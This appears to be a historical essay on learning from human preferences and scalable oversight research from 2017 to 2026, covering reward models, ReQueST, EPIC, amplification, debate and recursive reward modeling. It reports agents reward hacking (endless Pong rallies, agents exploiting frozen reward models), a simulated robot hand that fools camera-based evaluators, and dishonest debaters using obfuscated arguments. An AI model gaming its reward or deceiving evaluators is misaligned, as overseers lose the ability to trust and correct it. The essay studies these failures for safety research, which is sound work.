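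The most instructive change was to collect all the comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence. Leike and colleagues described this as reward hacking. An agent that keeps exploring after the feedback stops reaches situations that no one has judged, where the reward model has to extrapolate. If the model overestimates the reward there, training steers the agent toward the mistake. Amodei and colleagues had warned about this weakness in 2016, and it had now appeared in a working system. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) followed up on the work.

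OpenAI reported a different kind of failure that does not appear in the paper. A simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object instead moved between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The evaluators saw a flat image and could not judge depth. OpenAI wrote that such agents "trick the evaluators", though this does not require any intention to deceive. Poses that looked like a grasp won comparisons, so the agent adopted them more often. The team solved this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to show depth.

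The two failures need different remedies. In Pong, a person who was still giving feedback could have rated the endless rallies poorly, and the reward model would have learned from that. In the grasping task, more feedback from the same camera would have made the problem worse, since every mistaken approval reinforced the wrong behavior. The researchers could fix it by adding white lines because they could see what had gone wrong and knew what people needed to see. There is no obvious equivalent for a task that people can't check at all. The grasping result is a single example from a blog post, without numbers, but it is more directly relevant to fears about advanced AI than anything in the benchmark results. Experiments with simulated raters that read the true reward would never have revealed it.

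Amodei told The Register, in *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* (2017), that the results were limited for the moment to very simple environments. He also suggested giving the system richer feedback, for instance by letting people use language or point to the part of the screen that showed the good behavior.

### Preference learning before 2017

Much of the idea was already old. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) had introduced TAMER, in which a person watches an agent and presses one key for approval and another for disapproval. TAMER learns to predict these signals and picks the action with the highest predicted approval. It doesn't plan ahead, because Knox and Stone assumed that a good trainer has already taken the long-term effects of an action into account. The agent in the 2017 system instead tries to collect as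 much predicted reward as it can over time, and the contractors had instructions to judge only what happened in the clip. One of the NIPS reviewers suspected that people were also taking future prospects into account, which might explain some of the cases where human feedback worked better than the true reward.

Nine people trained TAMER agents to play Tetris, and nineteen trained them on Mountain Car, a task in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. At least a quarter of the trainers for each task couldn't program. By the third game, the Tetris agents were clearing about 66 lines a game, a level that agents learning on their own took far longer to reach. The best automatic methods eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games. TAMER showed that ordinary people could teach an agent quickly, but a person had to watch the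 agent live, which is impractical for an Atari player that trains for thousands of hours.

Others replaced approval with comparisons. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, were interested in robot swarms, where even an expert may be unable to write a reward or demonstrate the right behavior but can still say which of two attempts was better. Their system shows the expert one complete attempt at a time and asks whether it beats the best so far. From the answers it learns a linear utility, a weighted sum of the time the robot spends in each of several typical situations, and then looks for a policy likely to improve on the best one. In tests on Mountain Car and a simulated cancer treatment, with a program standing in for the expert, it took about 15 attempts to catch up with a method that started from an expert's demonstration. Akrour and colleagues also noted that an expert may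 like or dislike only a fragment of an attempt, and proposed learning preferences about fragments. Christiano and colleagues did something close to this with clips in 2017, but they took their way of asking from another 2012 paper, by Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli, who had compared short clips using simulated answers.

Even the allowance for careless raters had precedents. In *Interactive Robot Education*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag dealt with wrong answers caused by an expert's mistakes or lack of interest. *Programming by Feedback* (2014) also modeled the user's inconsistency and reported programming a real Nao robot with a few interactions.

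By then, preference-based reinforcement learning was a recognized subfield. Fürnkranz et al. (2012) had given it a formal framework in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, and Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017) reviewed it in the 46-page *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*. The closest forerunner that a reviewer named was *Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, by Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann (2016). Their system repeatedly estimated what the expert wanted, improved the policy, collected new attempts and asked for new preferences. It also used a similar S-shaped curve to turn differences in utility into probabilities. But the utility was a weighted sum of features fixed in advance, and the preferences in the experiments came from the true reward, not from people.

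Christiano and colleagues scaled up the earlier work. Akrour and colleagues had worked with systems that had up to four degrees of freedom, or with small sets of discrete states, while the 2017 robots had dozens of degrees of freedom. The Atari reward models learned directly from the pixels, without features designed by hand. The team collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as the earlier studies but used less than ten times as much human time, because a clip takes much less time to watch than a whole attempt.

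The NIPS reviewers disagreed about the paper's value. One expected it to get a lot of attention and wanted it accepted. Another called it a trivial extension of existing methods, "without any major difficulties", and a third found the contribution "rather incremental". The criticism is fair as a judgment of the algorithm, since nearly every part of the algorithm had a precedent. But the critical reviewers gave less weight to the experiments, which showed that training modern deep learning agents this way was practical. Christiano remembered many researchers doubting that it was.

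"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" refutes the claim that safety-motivated researchers neglected real learning systems entirely. It reports experiments on such systems and cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence* among the reasons for wanting a way to communicate goals to machines. Christiano had been writing about the approach as a route to alignment since 2015. The method's history gives more support to the claim that safety concerns were irrelevant to its development. Researchers who wanted to program robots, or to let ordinary users teach software, had already developed most of the ingredients, and one of them might well have tried deep networks before long. However, researchers worried about advanced AI applied the method to deep networks in 2017, and they also published its failures.

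## DeepMind experiments with learned rewards, 2018–2020

The agents that Christiano and colleagues trained in 2017 could learn only from behavior they produced themselves. This is a problem in games like Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must get past ladders, ropes and a rolling skull before scoring. An agent that starts by pressing buttons at random almost never gets that far, so people comparing clips of its play have no reason to prefer one over another. Between 2018 and 2020, DeepMind researchers worked on this problem with colleagues at OpenAI and UC Berkeley. They also looked for ways to teach an agent about dangers before it meets them, and to check a learned reward without training an agent on it.

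### Demonstrations before comparisons

In 2018 Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on nine Atari games using only comparisons between pairs of clips. Extra comparisons didn't help in Hero. The agents made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, where many of the pairs showed two clips in which the player scored nothing, and a tie gives the reward model very little information. Even a clear answer carries only about one bit, so a person giving roughly 750 answers an hour can provide a few hundred bits in that time.

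A demonstration conveys what to do much faster, since it shows an action at every moment. An expert game tester recorded between three and nine episodes of each game. The five episodes of Montezuma's Revenge lasted about 20 minutes in total.

Training began with imitation. The agent learned a function *Q*(*o*, *a*), which estimates the total future reward from taking action *a* after observing *o*, and it usually took the action with the highest estimate. To make the agent imitate the expert, training pushed the estimate for the expert's action above the estimate for every other action by a fixed margin. The team then drew the first 500 pairs of clips from the imitating agent's play, so the reward model was first trained on clips of an agent that already had some idea of how to play.

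In some runs the demonstrations also trained the reward model directly. A program paired each of the 1,000 clips with a random clip of the expert and marked the expert's as better, which produced 1,000 more comparisons without taking any human time. The agent then trained on the demonstrations again, with rewards from the new reward model. It went on to 500 rounds of ordinary training, each with 100,000 steps of play, some new comparisons and an update of the reward model. The formula and the loss were the same as in 2017. A full run used 6,800 comparisons, and the smallest used 1,133.

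In most runs the comparisons came from a program that read the hidden game score. Contractors supplied them in only one of the set-ups.

### Scores in nine games

The table gives average scores reported by Ibarz and colleagues. Both kinds of agent started from the demonstrations. The agents in the last column learned from 6,800 simulated comparisons plus the automatic ones.

| Game | Expert tester | Agent trained on the true score | Agent trained on a learned reward |
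|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 5,170 | 4,100 |
| Breakout | 38 | 310 | 85 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,930 | 1,200 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 106,000 | 35,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 4,640 | 3,000 |
| Pong | −8 | 11 | 19 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 42,500 | 52,000 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 21,800 | 14,000 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 12,400 | 500 |

About 1,000 comparisons were enough to beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. The clear exception was Private Eye, where comparisons made the imitating agent much worse unless automatic comparisons were included. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play, but they hurt performance in Enduro, where the tester was a fairly poor driver.

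Ibarz and colleagues called the agents superhuman in Pong and Enduro, but their human baseline was a single tester, who lost at Pong on average. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent scored less than a tenth of what the tester did, although comparisons alone had made no progress in that game. The choice of learning algorithm also made a large difference. Without demonstrations, the new algorithm scored about 1,600 in Enduro, where the 2017 one had scored zero, but only 3,000 to 4,000 in Beamrider, where the older one had reached 10,000. Small differences between the two studies are therefore poor evidence about human feedback.

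The agent scored very low in Seaquest because it kept its submarine underwater to shoot instead of surfacing for air, as the game requires. The team had hidden the end of each game from the agent and replaced it with a small penalty, which was less than the reward the agent gained by staying down and shooting. Comparisons also convey poorly how much better one outcome is than another, since a choice between rewards of 10 and 11 produces the same answer as a choice between 10 and 100.

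Agents trained on contractors' feedback did better than those trained on the simulated rater's only in Beamrider, and did clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. Contractors made mistakes in 5% to 10% of their answers, which mattered in Montezuma's Revenge but had little effect in most games. Their preferences also differed from the games' scoring. In Montezuma's Revenge they marked down clips in which the player died, although dying cost no points, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes let a ball go because the restart offered an easy hit.

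### Exploiting a frozen reward model

Ibarz and colleagues then took the reward model from the best run of each game, stopped updating it and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better than the first in any game, even though it had a finished reward model from the start. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

The team found out why by plotting the total reward predicted by the model against the actual game score over the course of training. In all three games, the predicted reward rose dramatically while the score collapsed, because the agent had found behavior that the reward model overrated. The plots show a single run for each game, but the gap is very large.

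This is a stronger result than the endless Pong rallies of 2017. Those came from a reward model that had seen comparisons only at the start of training, whereas the frozen models had already guided an agent to good play. But the frozen models had learned from clips of that agent, and a new agent encounters other situations. The models were also less accurate about short stretches of play than about long ones, and Ibarz and colleagues thought agents could exploit rewards that came at slightly the wrong moment. As a hypothetical example, if a model gave credit just before the player picked up a key, an agent could earn more by hovering beside the key than by taking it.

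With continued feedback, new clips show reward hacking as soon as the agent does it often, and the rater's answers correct the reward model. Ibarz and colleagues compared this to adversarial training, in which developers train a network on inputs chosen to fool it. They still saw the real score drop for a while as the predicted reward rose, especially when the answers contained mistakes, but the problem lasted only when the reward model was frozen. They concluded that keeping a human in the loop effectively prevented reward hacking in Atari games.

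That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because the rater in most of these runs was a program with access to the true score. In the other runs, contractors also gave feedback throughout training, but the Pong agent still dropped balls to get easy hits because their answers rewarded it. The grasping task of 2017 had the same weakness. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), DeepMind's research agenda published the same month, reproduced one of the plots and called reward gaming "possibly the greatest weakness" of the approach.

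Later work on language models found a similar pattern. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) collected new simulated preferences and retrained the reward model over four rounds. The gap between predicted and true reward narrowed, but a small gap remained whatever they tried. Reward models trained on preferences could still be exploited in 2026. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) extended the useful period of training by having a language model look for exploits and write penalties against them during training.

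### Rating behavior before it happens

An agent that is corrected as it learns must do the wrong thing before anyone can object. This is harmless in an Atari game, but it can do damage elsewhere. Leike and Reddy (2019), in *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours*, gave the examples of a robot that drives into a ditch and a program that sends an embarrassing email to its user's boss.

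*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) describes ReQueST, a method that collects human feedback before the agent acts. It starts with a dynamics model, a neural network that predicts what will happen after a given action. This network can be trained on random movement or on the behavior of an expert who stays out of danger. The program uses it to generate hypothetical sequences of behavior, a user rates each step, and a reward model learns from the ratings. Once the user is satisfied with the reward model, the agent acts by planning, predicting the results of possible actions and picking those with the highest learned reward.

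Random made-up behavior would waste most of the user's time, so the program adjusts the imagined actions step by step to get one of four results:

- The first kind of sequence makes several reward models disagree as much as possible, so the user's answer is informative.
- Another has the highest predicted reward, which brings out behavior that the model may be overrating.
- A third has the lowest predicted reward and often shows something dangerous.
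- The last is as unlike earlier sequences as possible.

The Atari agents exploited mistakes in the frozen reward models. The high-reward sequences come from an optimizer that deliberately searches for such mistakes in hypothetical behavior, so a person can correct them before any agent acts on them.

One experiment used a flat map with a goal and a trap. The agent started at the lower left, near the goal, during training and at the upper right, near the trap, during testing. Methods that learn from the agent's own experience found the goal at once but never discovered the trap, and they crashed in roughly 70% to 90% of test attempts. With enough ratings, the ReQueST agent stopped crashing and reached the goal in about 60% to 80% of attempts. In the video game Car Racing, the agent saw only images and had to cover as much road as possible while keeping off the grass. ReQueST's reward peaked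 at around 1,700, while the other methods stayed below 1,000.

All the users were simulated, and both worlds were simple enough for a network to predict well. The dynamics models had also learned from random movement, which may have included crashes. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) addressed several of these limitations in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*. Contractors spent 160 hours exploring a three-dimensional arena with open edges and 10 hours rating model-generated clips. The ReQueST agent then collected two of three apples on average. A conventional learner collected all three but fell off the edge more than 900 times before learning to avoid it. ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, depending on the size of the arena, and every fall during its training was a contractor's mistake.

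### Comparing two reward functions directly

Researchers usually judge a learned reward by training an agent on it and watching how the agent behaves, which can be misleading. Suppose a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the model correctly ranks A first and wrongly ranks C above B. The agent goes to A, and its behavior looks perfect. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the worst option.

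Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance called EPIC that compares the two rewards themselves. It has to ignore differences that don't affect the best behavior, such as doubling every reward or adding the potential-based shaping that DeepMind discussed in connection with the boat race. The first step removes any shaping by replacing each reward *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) with

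*R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + E[γ*R*(*s*′, *A*, *S*′) − *R*(*s*, *A*, *S*′) − γ*R*(*S*, *A*, *S*′)],

where E is an average over randomly chosen states *S* and *S*′ and actions *A*. Shaping changes the averages by exactly the amount needed to cancel its effect on the first term. The second step computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of moves. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

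In a simulated maze, a reward model trained on comparisons had a distance of about 0.07 from the true reward, and agents trained on it did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Two models trained on demonstrations had distances of about 0.6 and 0.8, and their agents did badly. Gleave and colleagues also built a reward, Mirage, to defeat the method. It matched the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it was higher than at the goal. Mirage's distance from the true reward was only 0.02 when measured on moves sampled from a random agent, yet agents trained on Mirage failed. The distance rose to 0.4 when the sample mixed random and expert moves. The researchers proved that a small distance limits how much an agent can lose by following the wrong reward, but the guarantee is weak if the sample rarely includes the moves that the trained agent will make.

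### Small domains and more capable systems

In the frozen-model test, the team set out to study a failure that theorists had predicted, so the test counts against the charge that the work was irrelevant. The failure requires only a strong optimizer and an imperfect reward model, and far larger systems have both. The team did not compare weaker and stronger agents, so the test did not show how quickly the danger grows with capability.

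These experiments also relied on advantages that are missing outside games. The researchers recognized the exploits because Atari games keep a true score, and EPIC can measure a model's error only when the correct reward is known. No such score exists for a task like giving good advice. Gleave and colleagues suggested comparing models trained in different ways and trusting those that agree, but this fails if the models share a mistake. The raters' task was also easy, since anyone can see a car leave the road. Rahtz and colleagues wrote that people can probably recognize unsafe states in tasks of current practical interest, but that a future system might tamper with its reward in ways nobody can recognize. For that case, they pointed to research on supervising AI with the help of other AI.

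## Amplification, debate and recursive reward modeling, 2018–2020

The methods described so far depend on people being able to tell good behavior from bad, but the grasping task of 2017 had shown that they sometimes can't. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had treated scalable oversight mainly as a problem of limited time and money for evaluation. By 2018, researchers at both laboratories were asking what to do when a person can't evaluate the work at all.

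*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of choosing between two designs for a public transit system. An AI that imitates human opinions about the designs will be no better than those opinions. Learning from long-term results means waiting ten years for each new data point. Rewarding something quick to measure, such as how satisfied users say they are, could teach the AI to manipulate people into giving high ratings. On the 80,000 Hours Podcast, Christiano also imagined an AI that justifies its design for a particle accelerator with a physics argument people can't follow. He said that people who always reject such proposals are "permanently foreclosing some large space of possible things" that AI could do for them.

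OpenAI researchers published proposals for debate in May 2018 and iterated amplification in October, and DeepMind researchers published one for recursive reward modeling in November. In all three, AI systems help the human supervisor.

### Iterated amplification

Suppose a person, H, is training a question-answering system, X, but can answer only simple questions alone. To answer a harder question, H writes a subquestion, gets an answer from a copy of X, repeats this for a fixed number of rounds, and combines the results into a final answer. Christiano and colleagues called this team of H and the copies of X "Amplify^H(X)". X then learns to give in one step the answer that the team reached in several. The improved X lets the team answer harder questions, and the process repeats.

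At the start, the model X answers at random, so the human H does no better with X's help than alone. X learns to copy H's answers to simple questions, and H can then combine X's answers to solve slightly harder ones. To save human time, a second network learns to imitate how H splits questions and combines answers, and it produces the training data for X.

For the transit designs, H might ask copies of X to compare costs, usefulness and risks. A copy working on costs could split its question again, into construction, maintenance and disruption to the city. Combining the answers takes value judgments, such as how much risk is acceptable, and Christiano and colleagues hoped that X would learn these along with the skill. DeepMind's AlphaZero had learned Go and chess in a similar loop, in which search improved a network and the network improved the search. AlphaZero could learn from who won each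 game, but amplification has no outside score, so its goal exists only in how H splits questions and combines the answers.

The key assumption is that a person coordinating several copies of X can do better than one copy alone. The collaboration can be inefficient, since X can still learn from ten copies that together do 10% better than one. Christiano and colleagues pointed to human organizations, which often outperform individuals despite office politics, a problem copies of X would not have.

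Their experiment used five artificial tasks, including finding the shortest path through a network of 64 points and working out the value of a variable defined in terms of other variables. In another task, X sees a list that sends each of 64 items to another item, and has to say where an item ends up after many moves. Five moves can be split into two, two more and one. Once X can answer for two or three moves, the team can answer for four to seven. X then learns to answer for those, and the process repeats up to 63 moves.

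A hand-written program stood in for the human, H. It split every question in a way known to be correct and could look up single facts, such as where one move leads. X was a Transformer, the type of neural network now common in language models. It learned the tasks almost as quickly as an identical network trained on the correct answers. Amplification took about twice as much computation per question as ordinary training. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the program, depending on the task, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers.

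The outcome of the experiments was uncertain because X was learning from answers that earlier versions of X had helped to produce, and small mistakes could have multiplied. They did not, at least when the splitting was perfect. But a program did the splitting, so the experiments did not test the part of the proposal that people doubted most. Christiano and colleagues wrote that the experiments "don't shed any light on whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks".

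### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other in front of a human judge:

1. Both agents see a question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. The judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information.
4. One agent's win is the other's loss, and training makes each better at winning.

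After training, the system can answer questions directly without holding a debate.

In the debate proposal by Irving and colleagues, two agents argue before a judge. Suppose the question is where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to hear every argument about Alaska and Bali, because each agent picks the objection most likely to win. The proposal assumes that, in this game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues said that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

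Their theoretical argument replaces the judge with a computer program, H, whose running time grows only as a polynomial in the length of the question *q*, for example as the square of the length. The questions that such a program can answer alone make up the class P. If an agent may offer a solution *x* and H only has to check it, the class is NP. Questions then have the form "is there an *x* such that H(*q*, *x*) accepts?" This resembles training on human feedback, where people can recognize a backflip they couldn't program. Adding an opponent changes the form to "is there an *x* such that, for every reply *y*, H(*q*, *x*, *y*) accepts?" With a polynomial number of turns, perfect play can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

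Counting the prime numbers below 2¹⁰⁰ shows how a weak judge can settle a huge question. There are about 10³⁰ numbers to check. One debater, Alice, states the total and how many of the primes lie in the lower half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong, and the other debater, Bob, says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and after about 100 rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. Alice's best strategy is therefore to give the right total. The argument assumes that both debaters can work out the true counts, which no practical system could do by brute force. Irving and colleagues described the comparison with complexity classes as only an analogy.

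"AI safety via debate" reported one machine learning experiment, which used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that had learned to recognize a digit from a few of its pixels. The debaters saw the whole image. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels, which they could not falsify. The table gives the judge's accuracy.

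| Pixels revealed | Chosen at random | Debate, liar free to change the lie | Debate, liar commits to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The last column is a demanding measure because the honest player got credit for an image only by beating all nine possible lies, each in a separate game. Commitment mattered so much because it stopped the liar from switching to whichever wrong digit suited the pixels. Many of the successful lies passed off a 4 as a 9 or a 5 as an 8. Players could show only pixels with ink in them, so an honest player couldn't prove that a stroke was missing.

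The debaters, however, were search programs rather than learning systems. They tried 10,000 continuations before each move, with full access to the judge, and the researchers had assigned one of them to be honest. The experiment therefore showed that honesty had an advantage in this game, but not that training would produce honest agents. It also used a judge that had less information than the debaters as a substitute for one that reasons less well. Irving and colleagues acknowledged this substitution, which they made because few systems in 2018 were better than people at any suitable task.

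They also built a website where people debated whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, with each debater allowed to reveal one pixel. In informal games, they found lying extremely difficult. A liar who said a cat's green eye was a blade of grass soon had to explain why there was no green around it. They worried, among other things, that judges would believe whatever they already wanted to believe, and that training AI to be convincing "sounds similar to training for deception".

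Debate came out of an attempt to understand amplification, and both work through a large tree of subquestions. A person, or a network imitating one, chooses the subquestions in amplification, while debate relies on an opponent trained to win to find the weak point in the other side's argument. This should help when a person wouldn't know what to ask. Elizabeth Barnes, who later worked on debate at OpenAI, said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that the aim is an overseer that knows everything the model knows.

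### Human debaters and obfuscated arguments

Language models could not yet hold a serious debate, so in 2019 an OpenAI team used people as both debaters and judges. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues explained the reasoning in *Writeup*, published in February 2020. A layperson who pays a physicist according to how good the answers look will encourage lazy and wrong answers. Rules that get honest answers from the physicist might also work for an AI with superhuman knowledge of physics.

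The team took questions from the book *Thinking Physics*. One was whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. The team wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. They chose such a high threshold because the honest debater was supposed to have a systematic advantage, not a slight one.

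Free-form debates did not work reliably, even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters dodged questions, pretended not to understand them, and steered the discussion away from their weak points. The team then made the debaters pick one disputed claim at a time and argue only about that. The dishonest side exploited ambiguity instead, claiming to have meant whatever suited the current stage of the argument. To counter this, the team added cross-examination, in which a debater questions an earlier copy of the opponent that doesn't know how the debate has gone since. A liar must either settle every detail in advance or risk contradictions. In theory this extends debate from PSPACE to the larger class NEXP, and Barnes and colleagues reported that it also seemed to help in practice.

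In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano reported in December 2020 that a dishonest debater can often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side can locate. They found no remedy for this problem. In an invented example, if one step of a 1,000-step argument is false, a judge who checks 20 steps at random has a 2% chance of finding it. The honest debater knows the conclusion is wrong but can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is sound.

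Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a very large product of two primes. A known test proves that the number isn't prime without finding its factors. The dishonest debater claims that it has no factor below some number X and none above X. At least one of these claims is false, but an opponent who could always tell which would be able to factor the number. Barnes and Christiano didn't think this trick would defeat debate, since a judge could learn that factoring is much harder than testing whether a number is prime. They worried more that they could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had been studying, and that these looked much like honest ones. Some of the honest arguments had around 30 steps with less than half of the argument written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single step to reach the right verdict.

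Barnes and Christiano concluded that they had been too optimistic. The 2018 theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Debaters with limited computing power can establish a conclusion only if its argument is small enough to search for flaws or robust enough to hold despite a few, and many important decisions have no such argument. Barnes and Christiano expected amplification to have the same limit.

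These experiments involved no learning system, so they don't answer the charge of neglecting empirical machine learning. They are evidence, though, that present experiments can inform work on future systems. Colleagues had raised the general problem in theory years earlier. The human debates showed that people could easily create it on purpose, and the researchers who had proposed debate lowered their expectations of the method as a result.

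### Recursive reward modeling

In DeepMind's 2018 agenda, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike and colleagues proposed repeatedly applying the method that the two laboratories had already tried on Atari games. A user first trains an agent, A₁, with an ordinary reward model on a task that the user can judge. A₁ then helps the user judge the work of a more capable agent, A₂. A₁ might summarize material, check details or solve part of the evaluation, and the user's assisted judgments train the reward model for A₂. A₂ in turn helps train A₃.

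Leike and colleagues gave the example of an agent that writes fantasy novels. A user would have to read an entire novel to give a single piece of feedback. Assistants could summarize the plot, check the grammar, trace how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. Each job is narrower than writing a novel, and the user can train an assistant for it with ordinary reward modeling. They described recursive reward modeling as a form of iterated amplification in which the agent learns from a reward model instead of imitating answers.

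The agenda rests on two assumptions. The first is that a system can learn users' intentions accurately enough. Most people can understand each other's intentions, and neural networks had already learned other fuzzy concepts, such as the difference between a cat and a dog. The second is that, for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing it. This is supported by the widespread belief that P and NP are different, which would mean that some solutions are hard to find but easy to check. The second assumption fails for yes-or-no questions, where checking a bare answer can be as hard as finding it, but Leike and colleagues argued that it holds again if the user also asks for an explanation. The obfuscated physics arguments are a reason to doubt this, because nobody could check the explanations in them.

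Leike and colleagues listed five challenges:

- People may be unable to supply enough feedback for an accurate reward model. The task could get easier with more capable agents, if these have already learned concepts such as fairness.
- The reward model has to be accurate about situations the agent has never visited.
- Agents may hack the reward, as they did with the frozen Atari models, or tamper with the process that computes it. Super Mario World lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game, so an agent could in theory write its own score.
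- Some outcomes are unacceptable even once, such as a cooking robot using a poisonous ingredient.
- An agent may fail to learn the behavior that a correct reward calls for, which they called the reward-result gap.

Recursion also adds risks. If the assistants leave out some aspect of the work, the new agent may optimize that aspect in an arbitrary direction, and mistakes by A₁ might lead to larger mistakes in A₂. Leike and colleagues suggested having one agent criticize another's plan for dividing up an evaluation, but they did not settle whether errors would grow or shrink. They had evidence for the first step from the Atari and robotics experiments, but offered recursion only as a proposal. They also warned that carrying out the agenda would not necessarily achieve alignment.

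### Aligned parts and an aligned whole

Yudkowsky doubted that the recursive step could work. "Not every system of locally aligned parts has globally aligned output," he wrote in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*. He asked readers to imagine many well-meaning people who each work for one day, pass messages along and never see the whole task. He called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about a man who follows written rules for answering in Chinese without understanding the language. If the bureaucracy invents an advanced mathematical method that none of its members understand, their good intentions can't control how it uses the method. He argued that either the parts are too limited to produce great ability, or the ability comes from their interactions, which nobody has shown to be safe.

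Christiano agreed that aligned parts do not guarantee an aligned whole, but replied that misalignment "isn't a thing that magically happens" and results from particular optimization pressures. He wanted to start with weak agents free of harmful optimization, combine them in a way that adds ability without introducing such optimization, and repeat. He conceded that a group of aligned agents could still carry out a dangerous search that none of them intended, in which case amplification would fail. He thought the real disagreement was about how far thinking can be broken into parts, and proposed finding simple tasks on which the two sides' intuitions differed and running the experiment.

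They also disagreed about imitation. Yudkowsky liked the idea that a perfect copy of a decent person would be as trustworthy as the person, but thought such a copy would be harder to build than a system that merely outperforms people. Christiano replied that he did not rely on perfect imitation. He hoped a more capable overseer could catch harmful side effects by inspecting the weaker agent's reasoning. He called this a hard problem too, but saw no reason to think agent foundations would avoid it.

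The 2018 amplification experiment can't settle this dispute, because it used tasks with a known, correct way of combining the parts. The human debates give Yudkowsky's worry some support, since a judge could find almost every step of an obfuscated argument acceptable and still reach a false conclusion. In *What just happened*, Ngo calls the three proposals "maybe-probably-equivalent" and broadly sides with Yudkowsky. Christiano had invited people in *Prize for probable problems* to find obstacles that would defeat his approach, and wrote there that he did not yet have a solution.

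### Debate after 2020

By the end of 2020, these ideas had spread much further in papers than in experiments. Many of the approaches in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) build on amplification. But none of the projects described here had trained language models to debate, to split up questions for a person or to help a person evaluate another model. Ngo writes that this "next thing" after RLHF never really came. Research did continue, particularly on debate. The slides of *alignment workshop 2023* (2023) list debate before a human judge as the main scalable oversight agenda of two researchers at Anthropic, and credit the 2018 paper.

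Theorists have weakened some of the original assumptions. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed rules under which an honest debater can win with a polynomial amount of computation, even against a dishonest one that uses exponentially more. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) addressed obfuscated arguments. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) says that method made progress, but that its guarantees hold only on average and for a weaker notion of equilibrium. Its own protocol gives worst-case guarantees under which honesty is the best strategy whatever the opponent does. Both protocols cover only sufficiently stable problems, roughly those where small errors in individual judgments do not change the answer. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) questions the emphasis on PSPACE and argues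 that theorists should focus on learning instead.

Experiments now use real language models and usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarizes studies from 2023 and 2024 in which judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. In many of these studies the debaters could read a passage that the judge could not see, much as the MNIST debaters saw the whole digit. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) recounts that the advantage was smaller on mathematics, code and logic when the judge was a weaker model but had the same information as the debaters. This matters because an overseer of superhuman AI would lack ability as well as information.

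The effect of debate also depends on whether the judge is a person or an AI model. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compared judges' answers before and after a debate, to separate its effect from what they already knew. People corrected themselves, while results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. This is encouraging for the original proposal, which had a human judge, but less so for plans to save human time by using a model as the judge.

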